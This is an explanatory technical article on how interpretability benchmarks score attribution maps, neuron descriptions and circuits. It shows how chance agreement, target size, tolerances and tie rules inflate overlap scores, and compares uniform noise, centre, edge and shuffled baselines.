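# Correcting interpretability benchmarks for chance agreement and target size

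## What do interpretability benchmarks score, and where does chance enter?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods produce explanations, and researchers compare the methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with a scoring rule. Many scoring rules measure overlap. A method picks out some pixels of an image, some inputs or some components of a network, and the score rises as its selection agrees more closely with a reference answer from the benchmark's builders. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because two sets from the same pool usually share some members however they were picked, and they tend to share more when either set is large.

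### What the benchmarks compare

An attribution map gives every part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to the model's output. For an image, the map is a heatmap. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews one large family of methods, which compute the scores from how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. To test a map, researchers check whether its strongest scores fall inside a box that somebody has drawn around the object in a photograph. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen point out in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) that the common tests of this kind all assume a good map should overlap the box.

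A neuron description is a short text stating which inputs make one unit of a network respond strongly. For example, the right description for a unit that fires on dogs and cats is "pet" (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*). *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early and influential scoring method. It marked the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% across a large image collection, compared those places with the pixels people had labeled with each concept, and counted the unit as a detector of a concept if the overlap passed a low cut-off.

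A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one particular behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation graph, where nodes are typically attention heads or larger blocks and edges represent information flowing between them. A discovery method usually scores every component and keeps those above a threshold. Much of the testing uses the language model GPT-2 small and the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *IBCircuit* (2026) uses a circuit that earlier researchers published for this task as an answer key, counting the nodes in that circuit as positives and all others as negatives. Many circuit benchmarks have no answer key and instead test whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own.

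Benchmarks in all three areas compare a flagged set with a target. The flagged set is the bright pixels, the inputs that activate the unit, or the components the method kept. The target is, respectively, the boxed object, the inputs that contain the concept, or the published circuit.

### The confusion table and its scores

Suppose an object covers 400 of the 10,000 pixels in an image. A thresholded attribution map flags 400 pixels, 200 of them on the object. Each pixel is either flagged or not, and either on the object or off it, so the pixel counts form a confusion table with four cells.

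| | Inside the target | Outside the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 true positives (TP) | 200 false positives (FP) | 400 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives (FN) | 9,400 true negatives (TN) | 9,600 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The target size *t*, the share of all pixels that belong to the target, is 0.04. The flagged fraction *q*, the share that the map flags, is also 0.04. The standard scores combine the four cells in different ways. The last column below is for a blank map, which flags nothing.

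| Score | Formula | Example map | Blank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.50 | undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.33 | 0 |
| F1, or Dice score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pixels | 96% | 96% |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that lie in the target, and recall is the share of the target that the map flagged. Accuracy is the share of all pixels on which map and target agree, and it is a poor measure here. The example map flagged half of the object and the blank map flagged none of it, yet both reach 96% because nearly all of the agreement comes from background pixels that neither map flagged. Researchers still report accuracy; for example, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives it alongside IoU and F1,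 and notes that it separates the attribution methods less than the other two do.

IoU and F1 leave out the true negatives, so a blank map scores zero. For a single image, each can be computed from the other, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). When the flagged set and the target are the same size, precision, recall and F1 all equal the same value *r*, and IoU equals *r* / (2 − *r*). That is why the example map scores 0.5 on precision, recall and F1 but 0.33 on IoU. The same relation holds for circuits. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads found at a fixed circuit size with the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task, and reports recall of 0.60 to 0.67 and a Jaccard index (another name for IoU) of 0.43 to 0.50. A reader who sees only the Jaccard figures might well think the method did worse.

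Precision and recall can swap names between fields. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "recall" is the share of firing inputs that contain the concept. If the firing inputs are the flagged set, that share is called precision. IoU is the same under both conventions.

Two further scores use the raw map, without a threshold. The pointing game counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside the target, and its score is the share of images with a hit. Relevance mass is the share of the map's total positive score that lies inside the target. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) proposed it as "relevance mass accuracy" in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, and Wang and colleagues describe the same quantity as the energy-based pointing game. If the example map gave its 400 flagged pixels equal scores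 and every other pixel zero, its relevance mass would be 0.5, the same as its precision. Both scores are still used. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video models, reports them and an overlap score on 300 annotated clips.

### Three sources of unearned score

First, target size can distort a score. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a "pet" unit that fires only on the dogs and the cat. If the unit is described as "animal", its precision is a perfect 1, because every picture shows an animal. Precision doesn't penalize this description for being far too broad, but IoU does, falling to 0.5 because the unit fires on only three of the six animal pictures.

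CLEVR-XAI shows the effect at scale. The benchmark asks questions about rendered scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Arras and colleagues scored the same attribution methods against two targets: the single object the question is about, which covers an average of 428 pixels in a 128 × 128 image (about 2.6%), and all objects in the scene, which cover 2,654 (16%). With the larger target, the relevance mass of Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, rose from 0.09 to 0.32. The relevance mass of layer-wise relevance propagation, the strongest method on the single-object target, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

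Such a switch can't lower any map's result, since the larger target contains the smaller one. A flat map, with the same score at every pixel, would have gone from about 0.03 to 0.16, so the larger target alone could account for more than half of Grad-CAM's improvement. The rest may well come from Grad-CAM putting more of its score on objects than on the grey floor.

Scores can also rise with target size for reasons other than chance. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions whose target had at least 1,000 pixels, the relevance mass of the plain gradient method rose from 0.49 to 0.82. The largest object in the collection covers 2,040 pixels, an eighth of the image, so a flat map would still have scored below 0.13, and area explains little of the increase. Arras and colleagues attribute it to easier questions, with fewer small or half-hidden objects, which seems plausible.

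The flagged fraction affects scores in a similar way. Recall is the easiest score to inflate, because flagging the whole image gives a recall of 1. IoU can't be inflated this way, but it can never exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. *READ* computes its overlap score from the top 25% of each map. For the 400-pixel object, that rule would flag 2,500 pixels, so even a map that ranked every object pixel first could not score above 400 / 2,500, or 0.16. If the object filled a quarter of the image, the same quality of ranking would score 1.

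Chance also enters when the threshold is chosen after seeing the target. Nguyen and colleagues turned heatmaps into yes-or-no masks at 19 cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.95 and kept the best-scoring cut-off for each method. This is a reasonable way to avoid handicapping a method with an unsuitable threshold. But each reported score is then the best of 19 attempts, and picking the best of 19 can raise the score of random noise too.

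A related test in the same study draws a box around the flagged region and counts a success if that box and the human-drawn one have an IoU above 0.5. Searching for the best cut-off gave 0.05, a very permissive value, for both attribution methods in the study. A mask that flags the entire image passes this test whenever the object's box fills more than half of the picture, which is common in photographs of single objects.

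### Nulls and chance levels

A null is an explicit model of a method with no information, and it is needed to measure how much of a score is due to chance. The chance level is the average score under a stated null.

In the running example, one null scatters 400 flags at random over the 10,000 pixels. On average, about 16 of them land on the object, compared with 200 for the example map, so the map's overlap with the object is clearly above chance. The same random scatter has an accuracy of about 92%. The chance level therefore depends on the metric as well as the null, and an accuracy of 92% may be a worse result than a score of 0.1 on another metric.

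A blob at the centre of the frame could also serve as the chance baseline, instead of random scatter. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the blob can overlap many objects without any reference to the model. *READ* reports a "Centre" control next to its "Random" one. It is debatable which of these should count as chance. Kappa, the best-known corrected index of agreement, uses one particular definition of chance, computed from the totals of the confusion table.

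Researchers can also measure a chance level. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied heart-ultrasound models and measured what share of the flagged region fell inside an expert's tracing of the left ventricle. Random maps scored the same way averaged 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. They note that anyone comparing the two groups' raw overlaps would mistake this difference in chance level for a difference in the models.

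### Why raw scores mislead in comparisons

If two methods face the same images, the same targets and the same flagged fraction, random scatter gives both the same chance level, so correcting for chance does not change their ranking on raw IoU or precision. If any of these differs, the correction can change the ranking. Bau and colleagues called their IoU score "comparable across networks", which is fair for networks tested on one image collection with the flagged fraction fixed at 0.5%. The claim does not hold for comparing a unit that detects sky with a unit that detects lamps, because sky covers far more pixels.

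Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, complain that studies apply thresholds and other settings too inconsistently for readers to reliably compare methods across papers. Their benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight vision models shows how high the chance score can be. In its pointing game, a peak placed uniformly at random hits the box with probability 0.59, the average share of the image that the boxes cover, and the random baseline they ran scored 0.61. On the 400-pixel object, a random peak would hit 4% of the time. A pointing score of 0.65 would therefore be a strong result on targets of that size but barely above chance on these boxes.

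The choice of target also affected Nishankar and colleagues' conclusions about methods. Grad-CAM and related methods had the highest pointing scores on convolutional networks and most transformer models. When the researchers replaced the boxes with pixel-level outlines of the objects and scored relevance mass, they concluded that this lead came largely from saturation of the box score, not from accurate localization.

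## What would a map that knows nothing score?

A map can hit many pixels of a large target by chance. The expected share of pixels hit this way depends only on the target size *t*, measured as a fraction of the image, and the flagged fraction *q*. The simplest null map flags a fraction *q* of the pixels uniformly at random, without using the image or the model, so each flagged pixel has probability *t* of landing in the target.

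### Chance levels under random flagging

In the average confusion table, true positives make up *tq* of the image, false positives *q*(1 − *t*), false negatives *t*(1 − *q*) and true negatives (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*). With *t* = *q* = 0.04, the true-positive share is 0.0016, which gives the 16 pixels out of 10,000 that hit the target by chance.

If a map flags a fraction *q* of the pixels at random and the target covers a fraction *t*, true positives make up *tq* of all pixels on average. Precision divides the true positives by *q*, so it averages *t*. Recall divides them by *t*, so it averages *q*. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, counts every flagged pixel once and every target pixel once, so it always equals *t* + *q*, and F1 averages 2*tq* / (*t* + *q*). Accuracy adds the true positives and true negatives, so it averages *tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*).

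These four results are exact if the method flags a fixed number of pixels. Then only the number of true positives varies between random draws, and each score increases linearly with it, so the average score equals the score at the average number of true positives.

IoU differs because true positives also appear in its denominator, *t* + *q* − TP. A lucky draw increases the numerator and shrinks the denominator, so it raises the score more than an equally unlucky draw lowers it. The true average is therefore slightly higher than the usual formula gives, *tq* / (*t* + *q* − *tq*). For the 400-pixel object, the gap is negligible, at about 0.1% of the score, but it is larger on coarse maps. With ten flagged cells and ten target cells on a 50-cell grid, the formula gives 0.111 and the exact average is 0.116.

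The pointing game and relevance mass use no threshold, so *q* drops out. A peak placed at a random pixel hits with probability *t*. For relevance mass, imagine shuffling a map's positive scores among the pixels. Each bit of score lands in the target with probability *t*, so the average share inside is exactly *t*, whether the map is smooth or has a single spike. (The spiky map will swing between 0 and 1 from image to image, while a flat map gets *t* every time.)

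| Score | Chance level | *t* = *q* = 0.05 | *t* = *q* = 0.2 | *t* = *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, pointing game, relevance mass | *t* | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Recall | *q* | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2*tq* / (*t* + *q*) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| IoU | about *tq* / (*t* + *q* − *tq*) | 0.026 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | *tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*) | 0.905 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

An IoU of 0.3 is almost twelve times the chance level in the first column and below the chance level in the last. Unlike IoU, accuracy has its highest chance level for the smallest target.

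Putting a benchmark's average target size into these formulas gives the correct average chance level for precision, the pointing game and relevance mass, because their chance levels are just *t*. For F1 and IoU, chance rises more slowly as the target grows, so using the average size overestimates it and makes a method look closer to chance than it is. Suppose half of the objects fill 5% of the image, the other half fill 55%, and the method always flags 20%. The average target size of 0.3 gives a chance IoU of 0.136 and a chance F1 of 0.24, but calculating chance for each image and then averaging gives 0.107 and 0.19.

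### The map that flags everything

For random scatter, the chance levels of IoU and F1 rise with *q* up to *q* = 1, where the map flags the entire image. Recall is then 1, precision and IoU both equal *t*, and F1 equals 2*t* / (1 + *t*). For targets covering 5%, 20% and 50% of the image, that F1 is 0.10, 0.33 and 0.67.

On a small target, this map gets nearly twice the IoU of a random scatter of pixels covering the same area as the target. So if a benchmark lets each method use its best threshold, the IoU to beat is at least *t*, not the lower figure in the table. This map also passes an "IoU at least 0.5" rule whenever the target fills at least half of the image.

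Random scatter can also pass such a rule if the benchmark draws a box around the flagged pixels before comparing, as in the localization test that Nguyen and colleagues used. If 400 pixels are flagged at random in a 100 × 100 image, a box that encloses all of them usually reaches all four edges and so covers the whole image. Boxing only the largest connected patch would prevent this when the scatter is sparse.

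The flag-everything map is a useful check on published numbers. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares maps with pixel-level outlines of the objects and averages each score over 19 cut-offs, from 0.05 to 0.95. On one vision transformer (an image model that processes pictures as grids of patches), an older method called IDGI has an IoU of 0.007 and an accuracy of 0.696. The paper's new method, ERIG, has an IoU 16 times higher, at 0.120, but nearly the same accuracy, at 0.705.

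IDGI's accuracy also lets us estimate the target size, *t*. A map that flags almost nothing has an accuracy of about 1 − *t*, so the objects must fill about 30% of these images. A map that flags everything would therefore score an IoU of about 0.30, two and a half times ERIG's. The same calculation for the other five models in the paper's main comparison gives an IoU of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for flagging everything, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for ERIG.

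ERIG's maps may carry information about where the object is even if their IoU is low. A sharply peaked map flags very few pixels at most cut-offs, and a small flagged set can't have a high IoU with a large object, wherever the pixels fall.

### Ceilings

For two sets of fixed sizes, IoU is highest when the smaller set lies inside the larger. The overlap is then the smaller set and the union is the larger one, so the maximum IoU is the smaller size divided by the larger.

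IDGI's IoU of 0.007 mostly reflects how little the map flagged. With objects that fill 30% of the image, that score corresponds to an overlap of about 0.2% of the pixels. A map that flagged only that 0.2%, all of it on the object, would also score 0.007. Some of the difference between IDGI and ERIG could have the same cause, but we can't tell how much from these averages.

The other thresholded scores have ceilings too. Precision can't exceed *t* / *q* when the method flags more pixels than the target contains, and recall can't exceed *q* / *t* when it flags fewer. F1 is at most twice the smaller size divided by *t* + *q*, and accuracy is at most 1 minus the difference between the two sizes. Here are the limits for a method that always flags 20% of the image:

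| Target size | Chance IoU | Highest possible IoU | Chance F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Suppose the method gets an IoU of 0.2 on all three targets. That score is about three quarters of the way from chance to the ceiling on the smallest target, a tenth of the way on the middle one, and a seventh of the way on the largest. Averaging the raw scores would treat the three results as equally good.

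Large sets also have a minimum IoU above zero. If *t* and *q* add up to more than 1, the two sets must overlap. When both are 0.6, the overlap is at least 20% of the image, so even a map that overlaps the target as little as possible gets an IoU of 0.2.

The ceiling remains even when the number of flagged pixels is fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives attribution methods from a two-player game on the network, reports the share of a map's 1,000 highest pixels that fall on the object. In images of 224 × 224 pixels, this is precision at a flagged fraction of about 0.02, and its chance level is *t*. An object of 200 pixels caps it at 0.2, even if the map ranks every object pixel first. The paper's test on the Pascal VOC photo collection admitted objects of as few as 64 pixels in the original annotation, and a target that small would usually limit a perfect ranking to a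 score below 0.1. The pointing game and relevance mass have no such cap, because a map's peak, or all of its relevance, can fit inside a target of any size.

### Tolerances and boxes

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) used the pointing game to test how well attention maps discriminate between the objects in a picture. The chance level is *t* in the strict version, where the map's peak must lie on the target itself, but software often applies a looser rule.

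TorchRay is a widely used code library that includes a version of the pointing game. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) released it with *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Nguyen and colleagues ran the game with its default tolerance, which counts a peak as a hit if it lands within 15 pixels of the target.

A 50 × 50 object in a 224 × 224 image covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, so a random peak hits it 5% of the time. The 15-pixel tolerance adds a strip along each side (3,000 pixels in all) and a quarter-circle at each corner (about 707 in all). This increases the area that counts as a hit to about 6,200 pixels and the chance level to 12%.

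The tolerance raises the chance level by a larger factor for small objects. The level rises from 0.8% to 4.6% for a 20 × 20 pixel object, and from 45% to 64% for a 150 × 150 object in the middle of the frame. When the code uses a tolerance, the correction should therefore subtract from the pointing score the share of the image covered by the widened target, rather than *t*. This share should be measured at the resolution where the code applies the 15 pixels, because the same tolerance matters less in a larger image.

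Bounding boxes also raise the chance level. A round object 50 pixels across covers 3.9% of the image, but its box covers 5%, and the box with the tolerance covers 12%, so the chance level triples even though the object and the map are the same. For a thin object lying diagonally, such as a leash or a fishing rod, nearly all of the box may be background. *Playing the Network Backward* uses pixel-level outlines for this reason, and notes that boxes "over-credit mass anywhere inside the box".

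### Ties at the maximum

The pointing game assumes that a map has one highest point, but many maps don't. Fong and colleagues' own method produces masks with only two values, so every selected pixel ties for the highest value. To get a peak they could score, they computed masks at four sizes, added them and blurred the sum.

Quantus, another evaluation library, instead counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the maximum lies on the object. Under this rule, a flat map scores a perfect 1 because all of its pixels tie and some of them lie on the object.

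Flat maps occur in practice. In a separate check, *Playing the Network Backward* randomized the weights in all convolutional and linear layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. KernelSHAP and LIME then produced constant maps, because the output no longer depended on the parts of the image they were testing. The tie rule would give these maps a perfect score.

Maps made of blocks get a smaller version of the same advantage. KernelSHAP and LIME divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and estimate one score for each patch by hiding patches and recording how the output changes. So every pixel in the top patch shares the maximum. If the 224 × 224 image is divided into 49 square cells of 32 × 32 pixels, a cell picked at random touches a 50 × 50 object about 13% of the time, while a single random pixel hits it 5% of the time.

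*Playing the Network Backward* measured the effect on 565 photographs with pixel-level outlines, using three classifiers. It scored each set of maps in three ways. The first was the Quantus tie rule. The second was the expected hit rate of one pixel drawn at random from those sharing the maximum. For the third, the researchers averaged every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels before playing the game, so that all methods had the same resolution. These are some of the results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16:

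| Method | Pixels sharing the maximum (median) | Any tied pixel counts | One random tied pixel | All maps in 16 × 16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV (one score per image patch) | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ (a form of layer-wise relevance propagation) | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| RG+Eq (the paper's own method) | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.919 |

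Under the tie rule, KernelSHAP leads LIME by six points and every other method by at least eight. When one pixel is instead picked at random from those tied for highest, KernelSHAP loses 13 points and LIME loses 20. KernelSHAP then falls behind LRP-γ and RG+Eq, whose scores don't change because their maps have a single highest pixel. On ResNet-50, KernelSHAP also falls, from 0.965 to 0.825, and LIME drops from second to tenth among the 13 results. On the third classifier, VGG-16, both methods lose 13 to 15 points but stay within a point of the leader.

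Differences of a few points among the corrected scores shouldn't carry much weight, since the 95% interval for a score near 0.85 is about three points either way. The superpixel methods' scores drop by far more than that. The correction also favours the paper's own method over KernelSHAP, but LRP-γ, an older method, still scores higher than both on the transformer.

Drawing one tied pixel at random is the better repair if the aim is a known chance level. Picking a block at random and then a random pixel inside it amounts to picking a random pixel in the image, so the chance level returns to about *t* for every method. Averaging over cells also gives every method the same chance level, but a higher one. TIBAV's maps already consist of 16 × 16 blocks, and its score after averaging stays at 0.878, as under the tie rule, so the third scoring must still count a cell as a hit if any part of it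 touches the object. On the 50 × 50 object, a random cell would succeed about 8% of the time.

That makes the large gain for LRP-γ, from 0.873 to 0.968, harder to interpret. Averaging removes isolated noisy pixels, which probably helps a fine-grained map. But the looser rule alone adds nine points to TIBAV's score, about as much as LRP-γ gained in total. The published scores don't separate the effect of averaging from that of the looser rule.

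Ties don't explain every high pointing score from a coarse map. Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, tested several methods that produce a 7 × 7 grid, including Grad-CAM, on 752 photographs with object outlines. They enlarged the grids with smooth interpolation, which normally leaves a single highest pixel. Grad-CAM still scored 0.945 in the pointing game on VGG-16, against 0.793 for a plain gradient map. *Playing the Network Backward* also enlarged Grad-CAM's maps smoothly, and drawing one pixel from those tied for highest lowered its score by only about a point.

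The same maps do much worse on relevance mass, where Han and colleagues report 0.431 for Grad-CAM and 0.394 for the plain gradient. Both metrics have a chance level of *t* here because they use the same outlines. If the objects fill 30 to 40% of the image, as they appear to in the ERIG comparison, a flat map would have a relevance mass of 0.3 to 0.4. Grad-CAM's peak would then land on the object far more often than chance, but the share of its total score inside the outline would be only slightly above chance. A broad blob centred on the object would produce this combination.

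A random pixel is also a weak baseline in the pointing game. When Fong and colleagues ran the game on Pascal VOC, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6%.

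## Which uninformed map is the fair comparison?

Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a method may beat uniform random noise only because its maps favour the middle of the frame. A benchmark needs stronger controls to rule this out.

### The centre baseline

Zhang and colleagues already included a centre baseline in their pointing-game results in 2016. They also reported scores on a "difficult" subset: images in which the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present. Fong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with newer methods. These are some of their results for the classifier ResNet-50 on two photo collections, in percent (all images / difficult images):

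| Method | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Deconvolution | 68.6 / 44.7 | 30.0 / 21.9 |
| Plain gradient | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |

Deconvolution, an early method that runs the network's layers in reverse, does slightly worse on the full VOC set than pointing at the centre. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for layer-wise relevance propagation on one network, where it scored 68.1% and the centre scored 69.5%. The plain gradient beats the centre by less than 3 points on all VOC images but by 14 on the difficult ones. The two best methods beat it by about 21 points on all images and 40 on the difficult ones, far too much for centring to explain.

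Neither table includes a random-pixel baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 69.6% comes from large targets and how much from centring. On the video clips in *READ*, noise scores 0.44 in the pointing game and the central blob scores 0.70, so centring adds 26 points. On the mid-sized model, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) scores 0.66, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, scores 0.70. Both score well above noise, but neither beats the blob. The paper's own method scores 0.81, and MambaLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of network, scores 0.90.

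### What real maps share with uninformed ones

Real maps are usually smooth, and this alone makes large overlaps more likely. Suppose the 400-pixel object is a 20 × 20 square in the middle of the 100 × 100 image. A map that scatters 400 flags at random almost never hits more than 30 object pixels. A map that flags one 20 × 20 patch at a random position inside the frame misses the object completely about three times in four. But about once in 27 times, it covers at least 200 object pixels, the number the example map hit.

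The average overlap also rises, from 16 pixels to 24, because a patch that has to fit inside the frame covers the middle more often than the borders. Chance hits average out over hundreds of images, but this bias towards the middle does not. Smooth noise is therefore a better control than scattered pixels, especially for judging a single image.

The network itself can also bias maps toward a particular position. VideoMamba, the video model in *READ*, processes a clip in two directions, and in the backward direction the first frame comes immediately before the point where the classifier reads the result. On one collection of 300 clips, Layer-CAM gave its highest frame score to the first frame in 86.7% of clips and MambaLRP did so in 67.0%, compared with 6.2% by chance. When the researchers fed pure noise to a model trained on another collection, MambaLRP's frame scores still fell steadily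 from early to late frames, with a correlation of −0.72, so the pattern can't have come from the video.

This kind of bias can also push a method below chance. On instructional videos with one annotated step, Layer-CAM's highest-scoring frame fell inside the step in 17.7% of clips, compared with 44.3% for noise. Layer-CAM chose the first frame in 71.7% of clips from this collection. The central blob scores every frame equally, and its hit rate was 7.3%, probably because the software breaks the tie by choosing the first frame. If so, 7.3% is the hit rate for the first frame, and Layer-CAM's hit rate when it chose any other frame was about 44%, the same as noise.

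These are the main candidates for a control, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Control | What it has in common with a real map | What a method shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | At most the number of flagged pixels | The overlap exceeds that of random scatter |
| Noise as smooth as the map | Smoothness and grid size | The overlap is more than a lucky patch |
| Central blob | Smoothness and centring | The map locates targets better than a guess at the middle |
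| Edges of the image | The visible outlines of objects | The map adds something to the outlines |
| The method's maps for other images | Smoothness, grid, centring and any bias from the network | The map depends on this particular image |

The last control gives each method its own chance level. Researchers pair every target with maps that the method made for other images, score these mismatched pairs as usual, and average the scores. A method that produces the same map for every image scores no better than this average. However, an edge map would beat it without using the model at all, so mismatched maps can't replace the edge control.

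### Shuffled scores in eye-tracking research

Researchers who predict where people look in photographs had to deal much earlier with centre bias, people's tendency to look at the middle of a scene. Tatler analysed it in a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Vision*. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) reports that a plain central blob often beats some prediction models on the standard scores. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some models improved greatly just by giving more weight to the centre or cutting off the borders.

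The usual score is the ROC AUC, which here is the probability that a map ranks a point people looked at above a random point in the image. The shuffled version replaces the random points with points people looked at in other images. Those points are mostly central as well, so a central blob ranks them as highly as the real ones and scores about 0.5. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared the two scores on 300 photographs:

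| Prediction | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Where people looked in another image | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Central blob | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Where one person looked | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Estimated limit with infinitely many people | 0.92 | 0.81 |

On the ordinary score, the blob does almost as well as one person's actual eye movements. It also beats a map from another image, so a single mismatched map can be a weaker control. Shuffling removes the advantage of both the blob and the mismatched map.

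Shuffling can overcorrect, though. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that it penalizes a model for predicting the centre, even though people look there. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that it may favour maps biased towards the edges of the frame. In an example from *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention*, a model outscored the ground truth map.

Information gain avoids this penalty. It measures, in bits, how much better a model predicts each fixation than a centre-based prediction does. But it treats a map as a probability distribution, and near-zero values can lower the score sharply. In the same comparison, one person's fixations scored −8.49 bits, far below the uniform map's −1.24. Most attribution maps aren't probability distributions, so researchers would have to convert them first, and the result could depend heavily on how they did it.

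*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) used the shuffled score to compare the attention maps of game-playing neural networks with human gaze, taking gaze positions from other frames as the negatives. All the networks scored above chance, but none scored clearly higher than the rest.

### Three controls against fifteen methods

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) gave trivial controls and attribution methods the same test in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They trained a detector of AI-generated photographs for product reviews, then examined whether attribution maps could show a moderator the evidence behind the detector's decisions. The localization test used 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. The target was the region they had instructed the tool to change.

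For each photograph, they scored 15 maps from attribution methods and three from controls that ignore the detector (noise, a central blob and the image's edges). One method, RISE, produced positive scores on only five photographs, so its pointing score of 0.800 means little. The table below omits it and shows in brackets how many of the other 14 methods scored higher than each control. Pixel average precision measures how well a map ranks target pixels above the rest, and a random ranking scores about *t*.

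| Score | Noise | Central blob | Edges | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel average precision | 0.170 (11) | 0.462 (1) | 0.380 (3) | 0.466 |
| Relevance mass | 0.168 (11) | 0.216 (6) | 0.252 (4) | 0.287 |
| Pointing game | 0.075 (14) | 0.560 (1) | 0.650 (0) | 0.605 |

If noise were the only control, most of these methods would seem to locate the edits. But the edge map beats all of them in the pointing game, perhaps because inserted objects have strong outlines. On pixel average precision, only the researchers' own ensemble of three region-based maps scores above the blob, and the two are effectively tied, with 95% intervals of 0.425 to 0.506 and 0.420 to 0.504. Occlusion, which blurs one patch at a time and records how the detector's output changes, is the best method on the other two scores but reaches only 0.256 on pixel average precision.

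The blob's weaker result on relevance mass depends on its width. Narrowing the blob changes its relevance mass but not its average precision or pointing score, because the pixels stay in the same order. If the blob shrank to a single point, its relevance mass would be 0.560, equal to its pointing score and almost twice that of the best method. The six methods that beat the blob on relevance mass therefore beat only a very broad one, with a standard deviation of 35% of the frame.

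Attribution maps can gain relevance mass in the same way. Kuturin and colleagues tested a display version of their ensemble that removes the lowest 80% of each map's values. On the full set of 368 edits, this raised relevance mass from 0.278 to 0.476 but lowered average precision from 0.486 to 0.434. A fair comparison on relevance mass would need a control map as concentrated as the method's map.

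The ensemble and the blob tie overall, but their scores differ when the edits are split by whether the detector found them. It detected only 75 of the 200 edits. The paper gives a second set of averages that count every missed edit as zero, 0.200 for the ensemble and 0.175 for the blob. Dividing these by the share of edits detected gives the average precision on those 75 photographs, which is 0.53 for the ensemble and 0.47 for the blob. On the missed edits, the averages work out to 0.43 and 0.46. The blob scores about the same in both groups, as expected of a map that doesn't depend on the detector. The ensemble scores ten points higher on the detected edits, which suggests that it carries some information the blob lacks. With only 75 photographs, its six-point lead over the blob could still be due to chance.

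### The effect of edit size

A large edit nearly always covers the middle of the frame, so the blob does best on large edits. In the 200-photograph test, it scored 0.925 on the eight largest edits, while the ensemble scored 0.743. On 58 small edits, the ensemble scored 0.336 and the blob scored 0.290.

Kuturin and colleagues give intervals for this split only from a run that used an earlier version of the detector on all 368 edits. They computed the intervals by resampling whole scenes, because many of the edits share a background photograph.

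| Share of the frame edited | Scenes | Ensemble's lead over the blob (average precision) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 4 | −0.025 | −0.074 to 0.011 |
| 1–5% | 71 | 0.098 | 0.026 to 0.169 |
| 5–15% | 113 | −0.031 | −0.087 to 0.028 |
| 15–35% | 80 | −0.072 | −0.125 to −0.023 |
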